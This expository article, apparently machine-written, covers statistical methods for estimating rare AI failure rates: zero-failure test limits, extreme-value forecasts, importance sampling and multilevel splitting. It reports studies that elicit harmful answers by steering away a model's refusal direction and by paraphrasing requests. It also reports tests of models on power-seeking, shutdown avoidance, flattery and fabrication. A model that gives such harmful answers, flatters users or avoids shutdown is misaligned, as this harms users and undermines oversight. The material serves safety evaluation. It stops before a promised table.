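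Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour flight. Testers running one copy would wait, on average, about 1.14 million years for a single failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would still wait 114 years. To show with 95 percent confidence that the chance of failure is no higher than one in a billion per flight, they would have to run the tests for about three times as long without a failure.

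They also examined two apparent shortcuts. One is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In one program from an earlier experiment, the failure probability per input fell from 98 percent after the first repair to 0.08 percent after the sixth. If the trend had continued, the program would have met the aviation requirement after 23 repairs, but finding the last of those bugs would have taken about 340,000 years.

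Littlewood and Strigini found similar diminishing returns in a command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total running time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Bugs that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, so later bugs take longer to find and fixing them improves the program less.

The other shortcut is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote. If three versions each fail on one input in a million and fail independently, two or more will fail together on only about 3 inputs in a trillion. But in an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of a program failed together much more often than independence would imply. Butler and Finelli warn that a test could easily miss this dependence. Versions that fail together once in 10 million hours,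 hundreds of times the rate independence would predict, would probably not do so in a century of testing.

Butler and Finelli concluded that engineers had to either relax the requirements to a level they could test or give up on demonstrating reliability by experiment. They made an exception for slow systems that testers can run much faster than real time. If a system receives one input a month and a test takes a tenth of a second, testers can expect to wait 16 days for a failure. They can't speed up a language model this way, because generating a test output takes as long as generating a real one.

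In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini looked back at the debate after 20 years and found their basic message still valid. Cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, but this shifted the doubts to whether the simulation was faithful and whether the program checking the results was correct. The lowest failure probability that testing can support depends on the system, the available evidence and how much testing someone will pay for. They therefore rejected a common reading of their earlier paper, that no test can support a probability below 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000.

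*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that the safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for its most demanding level, but also acknowledges that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

### Driving to a safety record

In 2013, the United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), used the zero-event formula to calculate that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that their death rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. Estimating a death rate of this size to within 20 percent would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet.

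Even a successful test would show only that the cars were no deadlier than human drivers. Americans drive about 3 trillion miles a year, so cars that matched the human fatality rate would still kill more than 30,000 people a year if they did all the driving. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety by test-driving alone before release. They called for other ways to demonstrate safety and for regulations that could change with the technology.

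Waymo has since driven distances on this scale. It counts 170.7 million miles without a human driver through December 2025. EVwire (2026) reports more than 220 million through March 2026, with over 4 million more each week. At that pace, the total would have passed 275 million in about July 2026.

This doesn't contradict Kalra and Paddock, who asked what a company could show before releasing its cars, because Waymo accumulated most of its record after putting driverless cars on public roads. The 275 million figure also assumes no deaths, and a single death would raise it to about 435 million.

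A long record may also cover changing conditions. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, describes a study of driverless cars in San Francisco. The cars started out in areas where crashes were less common than in the county as a whole. After the commercial launch, they drove more in dense areas. The crash rate expected of human drivers on the same routes was then over 30 percent above the county's, so the early miles were a poor guide to the later ones.

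Derek Jones's *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 mailing-list message, quotes Strigini's defence of the 275-million-mile argument. Strigini considers the conclusion right if distance without an accident is the only evidence and neither the system nor its use changes.

More common outcomes are much easier to test. Kalra and Paddock estimated that a few million miles could be enough to test the rate of injuries. In Atlanta, Waymo (2026) found a statistically significant 86 percent reduction in crashes involving injuries after 5.4 million miles. Over the same distance, a typical human driver would have had only about 1.2 crashes with serious or fatal injuries, which is too few for a useful comparison. The office agent's testers could count minor privacy errors instead of serious leaks, but they would then need evidence that the rates of the two rise and fall together.

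### Forecasting from the riskiest prompts

When no trial produces the behaviour, every trial counts the same, although some prompts may have come much closer to producing it than others. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use these differences to predict what will happen with more prompts than anyone has tested. For each prompt x, they measure the probability p(x) that the model produces the behaviour, which they call the *elicitation probability*, and then extrapolate from the highest values.

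The first step is to convert each probability into a score, using natural logarithms:

$$\psi=-\log(-\log p)$$

The score rises with the probability, from about −2.6 at one in a million to −1.5 at 1 percent and 0.4 at 50 percent. It spreads out the small probabilities and ensures that a forecast converted back to a probability always lies between 0 and 1.

The next step uses *extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Let S(ψ) be the share of prompts with a score above ψ. Jones and colleagues assume that for high scores the logarithm of this share follows a straight line:

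$$\log S(\psi)=a\psi+b$$

The slope a is negative because higher scores are rarer. They estimate a and b with an ordinary least-squares fit to the ten highest scores in the test. To forecast the score that only one prompt in n will exceed, they set S to 1/n, solve for the score and convert it back into a probability:

$$\psi_n=-\frac{\log n+b}{a},\qquad p_n=\exp\!\big(-\exp(-\psi_n)\big)$$

Here p<sub>n</sub> is the forecast *worst-query risk*, the highest elicitation probability among n prompts. The straight line implies that each tenfold increase in n multiplies the logarithm of p<sub>n</sub> by the same factor.

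Suppose the company measures the office agent's leak rate on each of 1,000 incoming messages. The tenth-highest rate is 1 in 10,000 (10<sup>−4</sup>), the highest is 1 in 1,000 (10<sup>−3</sup>), and the fitted line passes through both. Going from the worst message in 100 to the worst in 1,000 therefore multiplies the exponent by 0.75. Each further tenfold increase in messages multiplies it by 0.75 again, so the forecast leak rate is 0.56 percent for the worst of 10,000 messages, 2.1 percent for the worst of 100,000, and 5.4 percent for the worst of a million.

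The same curve can forecast the *aggregate risk*, which is the chance of at least one event if the model answers each prompt once:

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}\big(1-p(x_i)\big)$$

In the example, the riskiest 1 percent of messages would cause about five leaks per million, so at least one leak is almost certain. Nearly all of them would come from messages less risky than the worst one. Jones and colleagues likewise found that the aggregate risk can be high even when no single prompt is likely to produce the behaviour.

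### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each one, a language model wrote 100,000 prompts designed to obtain information about it. In most experiments, the event was the output of a specific sentence containing such information, because a program can compute the probability of a given sentence without sampling. They used between 100 and 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst-query risk among 10,000 to 90,000 others, then compared the forecast with the actual maximum.

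The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72 percent of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures describe the same set of forecasts, the other 28 percent were off by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. Many of the probabilities were tiny, however, and the average absolute error was below 2 percentage points.

When the method forecast the maximum among 10,000 prompts, its average error fell from about 2.2 orders of magnitude with 100 test prompts to 1.3 with 1,000. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude overall and barely improved with more data.

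The new method underestimated the worst-query risk 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for the bell curve. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they make a system look safer than it is. A valid 95 percent upper bound would be too low at most 5 percent of the time, so a company shouldn't use these forecasts as upper bounds. Jones and colleagues list uncertainty estimates among the improvements still needed.

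They also forecast how many prompts would have an elicitation probability above a chosen threshold when none of the test prompts did. The average error was about 0.8 orders of magnitude, compared with 3.3 to 4.0 for the bell curve. For the aggregate risk over as many as 500,000 uses, forecasts from 1,000 prompts were off by 1.3 orders of magnitude on average, compared with 2.5 for the bell curve.

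A model can give dangerous help in many ways that a single fixed sentence doesn't capture. So in a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled whole responses and checked whether each contained a key term. Their worst-query forecasts were off by 0.17 orders of magnitude on average. This is encouraging, but the experiment included only 10,000 prompts per setting, and a response can contain the term without being useful.

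The researchers also tested 100,000 sets of instructions for ordinary assistants, using multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The worst-query forecasts were off by 5 percentage points on average. In the cases that matter most, where no set of instructions in the test had made the bad answer the more likely one, their average error was 14 points, compared with 18 for the bell-curve forecasts.

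### When the extrapolation fails

The forecast assumes that future prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts. Attackers who learn from failed attempts and users who find new tasks for the system will change that distribution. Jones and colleagues studied only changes in the number of prompts.

Even without such changes, the ten highest scores may not include the prompts most likely to cause a leak. If one message in 1,000 makes the office agent leak data half the time, as in the earlier example, a test with 100 messages would contain no such message about 90 percent of the time. The line would then be based only on the riskiest ordinary messages and would not reflect the separate group with a much higher rate. A few unusual prompts among the top ten could also change the line's slope and shift a distant forecast by orders of magnitude.

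The straight line is an assumption. When the maximum of a growing sample settles into a stable pattern, extreme value theory allows three families of distributions, and Jones and colleagues chose the one called *Gumbel*. They justify this by analogy with the training of language models, where the logarithm of the prediction error falls steadily as the logarithm of the training effort rises. They reason that drawing more prompts is like putting more effort into finding a bad one. The forecasts will be too low if high scores are more common than a Gumbel tail allows, and eventually too high if the scores have a ceiling.

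The experiments extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to billions of queries, but checking this would require a test of that size. A company that has measured 1,000 prompts and expects a billion uses would be extrapolating by six orders of magnitude.

To avoid relying on fixed sentences, Angell and colleagues estimated the probability of a harmful response to each of 7,725 reworded requests, then used 30 percent of the requests to predict the highest probability among the rest. If a share F(τ) of requests has a harm probability of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new requests exceeds τ is 1 − F(τ)<sup>n</sup>. The predictions were close, but they covered only a little more than twice as many requests as they were based on. The requests were also 25 rewordings each of 309 originals, so if the random split separated individual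 rewordings, most of the requests being predicted had the same original as some of those used to make the prediction.

Forecasting also requires measurable probabilities. A prompt that produces no events in 100 samples has an estimated probability of zero and no usable score. The company would need tens of thousands of runs to estimate a leak rate of 1 in 10,000 for a single message, and tens of millions to do so for 1,000 messages, about as many as the plain test for a million uses. Jones and colleagues suggest reducing the number of runs by dropping prompts unlikely to be among the top ten, or by sampling in a way that makes the behaviour more common and then correcting for the change.

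## Can importance sampling measure rates too low to observe?

Estimating a leak rate of 1 in 10,000 for one message takes tens of thousands of ordinary runs. *Importance sampling* can cut this to a few hundred. Testers run an altered version of the system that leaks more often, then correct the result for the alteration. *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions* (Hesterberg, 1995) traces the method's use for small probabilities to calculations about nuclear shielding in 1950.

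### Correcting for the alteration

Take a single scenario, in which a supplier asks the office agent for a list of recent buyers. Let P(y) be the probability that the agent produces the output y, and let h(y) be 1 if y contains a leak and 0 if it doesn't. The leak rate p is the sum of P(y) over all the outputs that contain leaks. Suppose the testers draw outputs from a different source, the *proposal distribution* Q. Multiplying and dividing by Q(y) leaves the sum unchanged:

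$$p=\sum_y P(y)\,h(y)=\sum_y Q(y)\,\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}\,h(y)$$

The right-hand side is an average over draws from Q. The testers therefore draw n outputs from Q, give each leak the weight w(y) = P(y)/Q(y), count every other output as zero, and take the average:

$$\hat p=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(y_i)\,h(y_i)$$

A leak that the altered agent is 2,000 times as likely to produce as the real one counts as 1/2,000 of a leak. Over many repetitions, the estimates average out to the true rate, as long as the altered agent can produce every leak that the real one can. Calculating these weights requires the token probabilities of both versions, which outside testers of a commercial model often can't see.

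Suppose the agent's true leak rate in this scenario is 1 in 10,000. The testers add an instruction to attach any file the sender asks for, and the altered agent leaks in 20 percent of its runs. For simplicity, suppose the instruction makes every leak more likely by the same factor, 2,000. In 500 runs, the altered agent leaks about 100 times. The testers count each leak as 1/2,000, so the leaks add up to 0.05, and dividing by 500 runs gives the true rate of 1 in 10,000.

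With equal weights, the only uncertainty comes from the number of leaks. If the altered agent leaks in a share q of its runs, the relative standard error of the estimate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-q}{q\,n}}$$

which is about 9 percent here. The same formula works for plain sampling with p in place of q, and reaching 9 percent then takes about 1.25 million runs. With only 500 plain runs, the testers would have a 95 percent chance of seeing no leaks at all.

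In practice the weights vary, and this can use up the whole saving. If c is the standard deviation of the leaks' weights divided by their mean, the relative error becomes

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{1+c^2}{q}-1\right)}$$

An output's weight is a product of one ratio per token, so small differences build up over a long text. If the logarithms of the weights follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, then 1 + c<sup>2</sup> equals e to the power σ<sup>2</sup>. A relative error of 9 percent then takes about 1,600 runs if σ is 1, 34,000 if σ is 2, and 5 million if σ is 3, and at 5 million importance sampling is worse than plain sampling. In a 200-token answer, σ reaches 3 if the logarithm of each token's ratio varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.21. *Monte Carlo* (Owen, 2018) warns that importance sampling can make an intractable problem easy but can also give infinite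 variance.

The ideal proposal would produce only leaks, in the same proportions as the real agent. Every weight would then equal p, so one run would give the exact rate. But building this proposal requires already knowing which outputs are leaks and their total probability, so testers have to approximate it.

### The route that the altered system misses

An approximation can work well for one kind of leak and very badly for another. Suppose the agent also leaks in 1 run out of 1,000 by quoting an old email thread that lists the buyers. The true leak rate is then 11 in 10,000. The added instruction makes the agent attach files instead of quoting threads, so the altered agent leaks through a quoted thread only once in a million runs.

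In 500 altered runs, the testers have a 99.95 percent chance of never seeing a leak through a quoted thread. They see about 100 leaked attachments and report a rate of 1 in 10,000 with a relative error of 9 percent, but the true rate is 11 times as high. Nothing in the data would make them suspicious. Testers commonly check for a few very large weights that dominate the total, but here all the observed weights are equal.

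The estimate is still right on average, because the altered agent quotes the thread in about one of every 2,000 such tests. That leak has a weight of 1,000, so it adds 1,000/500 to the estimate and makes the estimated leak probability more than 200 percent. These rare, impossibly high estimates balance the many low ones, but a company that runs the test once will almost certainly get a low one.

Choi and Glynn (2025) describe the same problem in *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations*. A sampler may produce many events with moderate weights and a reassuring sample variance, yet never reach the region where the event is most likely under the real distribution. For events whose probability shrinks exponentially, they found that when a poor proposal gets too few draws, the estimator either records no events or estimates the probability of a smaller event contained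 in the one of interest. In the example, the testers have measured the rate of leaks by attachment and reported it as the rate of all leaks.

How many draws would be enough? Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, showed that under fairly general conditions the number is roughly e<sup>D</sup>, where

$$D=\mathbb{E}\left[\ln\frac{P(y\mid\text{event})}{Q(y)}\right]$$

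The average is over events as the real system would produce them. D is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a measure of how badly the proposal matches the outputs that matter. If attachments are the only route, e<sup>D</sup> is 5, since the altered agent leaks in one run out of five. With both routes, e<sup>D</sup> is about 240,000. For plain sampling it is 1/p, or about 900, so the altered agent is much worse than the original for measuring the total rate.

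These figures give only the order of magnitude. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) restates the theorem, whose error bounds include a term for how widely the logarithms of the weights vary. They vary very widely here, and the altered agent would actually need an average of about a million runs to produce one leak through a quoted thread.

Testers also can't use the formula to discover a route they haven't thought of, because they would need to know about that route to calculate D. Chatterjee and Diaconis acknowledge that it seems pointless to ask practitioners for a sample size based on a distribution they don't understand. They also call judging convergence by the estimated variance "fundamentally flawed." They prove that, with high probability, an estimate will pass this check by a sample size that depends only on the chosen tolerance, however hard the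 problem is. For a tolerance of 0.1, their upper limit on that sample size is about 2 × 10<sup>303</sup>, which is too large for the theorem by itself to matter in practice. But they report that examples of the failure are easy to find, and the two leak routes are one.

### What a clean record proves

Hesterberg's remedy is to run the unaltered system with probability a on each draw and the altered one otherwise. Hesterberg generally set a between 0.1 and 0.5. This mixed proposal produces any output y with probability at least a·P(y), so no weight can exceed 1/a, and the variance is at most about 1/a times that of plain sampling.

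With half the runs unaltered, the quoted thread appears about once in 2,000 runs instead of once in a million. The testers then need about 6,000 runs, instead of 3 million, for a 95 percent chance of seeing it. Plain importance sampling, which alters every run, would need only about 3,000.

The same reasoning shows what testers can conclude if the event never occurs. If the altered system produces the event with probability q, one draw from the mixture produces it with probability ap + (1 − a)q, which is at least ap. The probability of a clean record of n draws is therefore at most (1 − ap)<sup>n</sup>. Setting this equal to α gives the bound

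$$p_U=\frac{1-\alpha^{1/n}}{a}\approx\frac{3}{a\,n}$$

at 95 percent confidence. For 600 clean draws with half of them unaltered, the limit is 1 percent, compared with 0.5 percent for 600 plain runs. The roughly 300 unaltered draws would have given the same limit by themselves. The altered draws add nothing to the guarantee, because q could be zero if the alteration steers the system away from the only route to the event. If all the draws come from the altered system, a clean record gives no bound at all.

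To do better, the testers need to know something about q. If they could show that the added instruction makes every possible leak at least 2,000 times as likely, 600 clean runs of the altered agent would support a limit of 1 in 400,000. But this would have to be true of leaks that nobody has seen, and a clean record contains no leaks to check it on. Importance sampling efficiently measures rare events that the proposal does produce, but it doesn't prove that an event is absent.

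An importance sampling estimate is safer as evidence that a rate is high than as evidence that it is low. Because the weights are never negative and the estimate is right on average, it has at most a 1 in 20 chance of being 20 or more times the true rate. An estimate of 1 in 10,000 therefore supports the claim, with 95 percent confidence, that the rate is at least 1 in 200,000, even if the proposal distribution is poor.

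The 3/(an) limit assumes that the tester chooses between the two versions once for each whole output. If the tester instead mixes them token by token, by averaging their probabilities before each draw, the guarantee is far weaker. Each token then has at least its original probability multiplied by a, so an output of T tokens has at least its original probability multiplied by a<sup>T</sup>. When a is one half and T is 200, this factor is about 6 × 10<sup>−61</sup>, which makes the upper limit on the weights too large to be useful.

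Angell and colleagues mix the proposal with the original model at each token. They point out that any positive share of the original model keeps the divergence between the model and the proposal finite, though it can still be large. They also let the proposal write only the first t tokens before the original model takes over. With token mixing, this improves the factor to a<sup>t</sup>, or about 1 in 1,000 for 10 tokens with equal shares.

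### Harmful answers from models that usually refuse

Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to measure how often chat models answer harmful requests. They first showed how much a single response can miss. They took 313 requests from StrongREJECT, a public set of harmful questions, and added no tricks to get around the models' training. Five open models answered each request once by greedy decoding and 10,000 times at temperature 1. A separate model scored the answers, and the researchers counted scores of at least 0.75 out of 1 as harmful.

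| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The number of samples affected which model looked safer. Llama-3.1-8B at first gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but after 1,000 samples per request it had done so for more.

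The right-hand column is very sensitive to mistakes by the judge. If the judge wrongly flagged 1 harmless answer in 10,000, about 63 percent of requests would appear to have a harmful answer even if none did. Olmo's 17.9 percent suggests a lower false alarm rate, at most about 2 in 100,000 if false alarms are spread evenly over its answers. That rate is too low to explain Llama's 74 percent. But the judge might make more mistakes on some models' answers than on others', and Angell and colleagues list judge errors among the limitations of their method.

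Angell and colleagues' proposal is the same model with its tendency to refuse partly switched off. While a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called *activations*. They averaged the activations for a set of harmful requests and for a set of harmless ones, and used the difference to find a direction associated with refusing. Removing part of the activations along this direction, a form of *activation steering*, makes harmful answers more common. Stronger steering produces harmful answers more often, but they resemble the original model's harmful answers less closely, so the importance weights become more uneven.

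To find a compromise, they varied the strength of the steering, the share of the original model in each token's probabilities, and the point at which the original model takes over. They generated answers with random combinations of these settings and weighted the harmful ones to estimate which combination had the smallest divergence D. They ran this search on a tenth of the requests and used the best combination for all of them. The search itself relies on importance sampling, so it has the same weakness. If none of the combinations produced a certain kind of harmful answer, the search couldn't favour a proposal that did.

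For each request, they then compared the estimate from 1,000 steered answers with the rate among 10,000 plain ones. Most of the estimates agreed. Importance sampling matched the plain estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, a much smaller reduction than the factor of 2,500 in the example with equal weights. Angell and colleagues report that it could estimate rates of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples.

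The comparison is weakest at the lowest rates, which importance sampling is meant to measure. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, a plain sample of 10,000 contains one harmful answer on average and has a 37 percent chance of containing none. Angell and colleagues excluded requests with none, so the comparison doesn't test the method's accuracy where plain sampling finds no harmful answers. Even ten harmful answers in 10,000 are consistent with a rate anywhere from about 5 to 18 in 10,000. Agreement with such a noisy reference rules out large errors at moderate rates, but it is weak evidence of accuracy at a rate of 1 in a million.

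The method also worked for flattering the user and making things up, two kinds of misbehaviour that don't depend on harmful requests. The tests used two of the models and 20 leading questions for each kind. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for flattery, which was rarer.

Because each estimate took little compute, the effect of rewording could be measured across 25 paraphrases of each request. When asked how to make someone feel inferior because of their gender, Phi-4 had an estimated 5 in a trillion chance of giving a harmful answer to the original wording and 1.5 in 1,000 for the worst paraphrase. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimate rose from about 1 in a million to 19 percent.

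Plain sampling confirmed that the worst paraphrases drew harmful answers to more requests. With 100 answers to each of 100 requests, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11 percent of the requests in their original wording and 61 percent in their worst paraphrase. That share rose from 5 to 31 percent for Phi-4 and from 17 to 64 percent for Qwen2.5-7B.

Nobody has confirmed the very low estimates in the same way. An estimate of 5 in a trillion could come from a good proposal distribution when the answer is extremely rare, or from a bad one that missed the most likely kind of harmful answer. If 10,000 plain samples contained no harmful answers, they would support an upper limit of only 3 in 10,000, which is 60 million times as high. Such a low estimate suggests where the risk may be small but doesn't justify claiming that the system cannot produce a harmful answer.

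All these experiments used single-question conversations with models that answer without reasoning first. Angell and colleagues also give formulas for models that reason before they answer and for longer conversations, where a simulated user writes the user's messages. The weight is then a product of ratios over everything the model writes. A run of the office agent contains dozens of model responses, so keeping the weights from varying too much would be harder.

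### Rare outputs over many inputs

Angell and colleagues fix the request and sample the answers. Two years earlier, in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) instead drew inputs at random from a precisely defined distribution and always took the model's highest-scoring next token. They estimated how often this would be a particular token, chosen because it almost never scored highest. They used small transformers with one, two or four layers and tokens with rates between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. They were interested in safety, because a change in the inputs after release can make a very rare failure much more common.

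"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" tests two ways of applying importance sampling to inputs. The first calculates how each possible token at each position would affect the target token's score, then draws tokens that raise the score more often, treating the positions as independent. The second takes a random walk through possible inputs, favoring changes that raise the target's score. Both methods then weight the inputs that trigger the event by how likely they are under the original distribution. For the office agent, this weighting would require knowing the probability of every possible incoming email, which no company knows.

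Both methods also need to find inputs that trigger the event. Wu and Hilton illustrate the problem with SHA-256, a function for which nobody has a practical way to find an input that produces a chosen output. If a model misbehaved only when the SHA-256 output of its input matched a certain value, a search would find no such input and importance sampling would estimate the rate as zero. Someone who understood how the model worked could still estimate the rate by treating the function's output as random.

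*Activation extrapolation*, an alternative to importance sampling, doesn't need any input that triggers the event. The simplest version runs the model on ordinary inputs and records how far the target token's score falls below the highest score. It fits a bell curve to these gaps and calculates how much of the curve lies beyond zero, where the target token would have the highest score. If the average gap is five standard deviations, the estimated rate is about 3 in 10 million, even if the target token has never scored highest.

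The result here depends on the shape of the curve far from the data. A Student's t distribution with 10 degrees of freedom resembles a bell curve but has somewhat heavier tails. With the same mean and standard deviation, it gives a rate of about 1 in 9,000, which is 400 times the bell curve's estimate.

A more elaborate version, *quadratic logit decomposition*, works with the activations just before the model computes its scores. It transforms them so that their components are uncorrelated, then splits each set of activations into a part that points towards the target token and a remainder. Combining every part with every remainder turns 10,000 inputs into 100 million artificial sets of activations, and the estimate is the share of these in which the target token scores highest. The method assumes that the two parts are independent, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated.

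Importance sampling gave the best estimates overall in Wu and Hilton's experiments, and both approaches beat plain sampling. To score the estimates, they used a loss that depends on the ratio of the true rate to the estimate:

$$\frac{p}{\hat p}-\ln\frac{p}{\hat p}-1$$

The loss is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low, but only 1.4 for one ten times too high. This suits safety work, where underestimates are more dangerous, but the loss is infinite if the estimate is zero. Wu and Hilton avoided infinite losses by adjusting each method's estimates with a formula fitted to known true rates.

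Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that testers outside the laboratory won't know any true rates to fit the formula to. They propose a loss that stays finite when the estimate is zero, with an adjustable penalty for underestimates. They report that importance sampling often returns zero for the rarest tokens because it finds no input that triggers them, while quadratic logit decomposition tends to overestimate.

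Parulekar and Liu's method, which reaches the event through a series of more likely steps, often did best when the loss penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally. When the loss penalized underestimates much more heavily, quadratic logit decomposition could do better, because its tendency to overestimate worked as a safety margin. But this tendency was observed on small models, and nobody has proved that it holds for others.

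### Estimating a rate without running the model

Wu and Hilton did their work at the Alignment Research Center, which looks for ways to analyse a neural network's behaviour from its internal structure. The center has since moved to simpler networks and more theory. Its *Competing with sampling* sets the goal of working out how a network produces its outputs and using that to estimate their average at least as accurately as random sampling does with the same amount of computation.

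If a catastrophe happens only when three independent conditions are all met, each with a probability of one in a million, its probability is 1 in 10<sup>18</sup>, and plain sampling would need about that many trials to find it. Someone who knows this structure can measure each condition separately, with about 3 million trials in total, and multiply the results. But the estimate is only as reliable as the evidence that the conditions are independent. If they always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times the estimate.

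The center's first detailed results concern networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), simple networks that alternate between multiplying by a table of weights and applying a fixed function to each number. The algorithm starts with a description of the input distribution and works out how each layer changes it, without running any inputs through the network. The description consists of *cumulants*, which include the averages, the variances and further numbers that measure how far the distribution departs from a bell curve.

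To test the method on rare events, they made the last step output 1 if a value exceeded 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output was a probability. They gave the algorithm about as much computation as 5,695 plain samples take. With that many samples, plain sampling is less accurate than guessing zero once the probability falls below about 1 in 5,700. The algorithm's relative error was still under 30 percent at probabilities 100 times lower, or about 2 in a million. It beat the other methods they tried until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times lower.

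These networks had four hidden layers, each 256 numbers wide. In the tests of average outputs, the most detailed version of the algorithm fell behind plain sampling at eight layers, although in theory wider networks would restore its advantage. In 2026 the Alignment Research Center started a public contest to improve its algorithms for random networks.

Wu and colleagues have good guarantees only for untrained networks, because training gives the weights a structure that the algorithm doesn't take into account. They expect that a version for trained networks would have to separate this structure from the remaining randomness, which may require a record of the training process. The method also requires a mathematical description of the input distribution, which exists for random numbers or board games but not for the office agent's incoming mail.

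## Can a rare event be measured as a chain of likelier steps?

If testers can save a run partway through and restart it from that point, they can measure a rare event without altering the system. They choose stages on the way to the event, measure the fraction of runs that get from each stage to the next, and multiply the fractions. Engineers call this *splitting*, because each run that reaches a stage splits into several copies that continue separately. According to *Large deviations principle for the Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Algorithm* (2015), splitting and importance sampling both date from the 1950s.

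### Six steps of one in ten

Suppose the office agent can leak a customer list only by taking six steps in order. It must search the customer database, export the results to a file, start a reply to an outside address, attach the file, dismiss a warning and send the message. Let F<sub>i</sub> be the event that a run completes step i. A run can't complete a step without completing the earlier ones, so the leak rate is exactly

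$$p=P(F_1)\,P(F_2\mid F_1)\cdots P(F_6\mid F_5)$$

If each step occurs in one in ten of the runs that completed the step before it, p is one in a million.

To measure it, testers run the agent 5,400 times and save the 540 or so runs in which it searches the database. They draw 5,400 starting points at random from the saved runs, continue each one with new random draws, and save those in which the agent exports a file. After six rounds they multiply the six proportions. With n runs per round, each proportion has a relative variance of 9/n, so the relative standard error of the product is about

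$$\sqrt{\frac{6\times 9}{n}}$$

The relative error is 10 percent for n = 5,400, which takes 32,400 partial runs. Plain sampling needs about 100 million whole runs for the same accuracy. The true error of splitting is somewhat larger than the formula gives, because copies of the same saved run share its history.

For a fixed number of steps, the error is smallest when the steps are equally likely. A chain with one step at a probability of 1 in 10 and another at 1 in 100,000 would still take about 10 million runs, nearly all of them for the less likely step.

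The formula doesn't require the steps to be independent, because each factor is measured among runs that completed the previous step. But each step must be tested from the starting points that real runs reach, in the same proportions, because earlier steps can affect later ones. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) estimates that when an agent takes a step off the usual path to a solution, its next step is 22.7 percentage points more likely to be off the path too. A tidy starting point written by a human could therefore give a different success rate from the messy one the agent would have reached.

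### Letting an algorithm choose the steps

Many events have no obvious stages. *Adaptive multilevel splitting* creates them from a closeness score, which measures how near a case is to the event. The algorithm starts with a population of random cases, such as 2,000 inputs, and repeats six operations:

1. Score every case.
2. Set a threshold that a fixed share of the cases reach, such as the top 40 percent.
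3. Discard the cases below the threshold.
4. Copy randomly chosen survivors until the population is back to its original size.
5. Perturb each copy with many small random changes, rejecting any change that takes it below the threshold.
6. Multiply the running estimate by the share of cases that survived.

The algorithm stops when the threshold reaches the score that defines the event. If 40 percent of samples survive each round, estimating the probability of a one-in-a-billion event takes about 23 rounds.

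The perturbations keep the population from filling up with identical copies. They must also preserve the distribution that the original source would produce above the threshold, so the algorithm accepts likely changes more readily than unlikely ones. Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset (2014) proved in *Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Algorithms in an Idealized Case* that if the replacements are drawn from exactly the right distribution, the estimate is correct on average however many cases the algorithm discards in each round.

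### Splitting inside a language model

Parulekar and Liu applied the algorithm to Wu and Hilton's problem of estimating how often a random input makes a given target token the model's top choice. They used the same transformer sizes and the same range of rates, down to 1 in a billion. The closeness score is the target token's score minus the highest score of any other token, so the event occurs when this difference reaches zero.

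Text is awkward to perturb because it changes one whole token at a time, so Parulekar and Liu perturb the activations just before the model computes its token scores. Their algorithm needs a formula for how likely each set of activations is, and they use a bell-like curve with heavy tails. The result is the event's probability under that curve, which may differ from its probability under real inputs. Some of the activations the algorithm finds may not correspond to any possible text.

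The choice of curve can change the answer by orders of magnitude. On the hardest of the eight input distributions, an ordinary bell curve gave estimates at least 1,000 times too low for 11 of 12 target tokens. With the paper's chosen curve, one estimate was that far off, and with even heavier tails, none were. Repeating the estimate wouldn't reveal such errors, because five runs on the same token usually agreed closely. Variation between runs accounted for at most 1.2 percent of the variance in the errors.

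The table shows how much penalizing underestimates changes the comparison with quadratic logit decomposition, the form of activation extrapolation that tends to overestimate. Lower losses are better.

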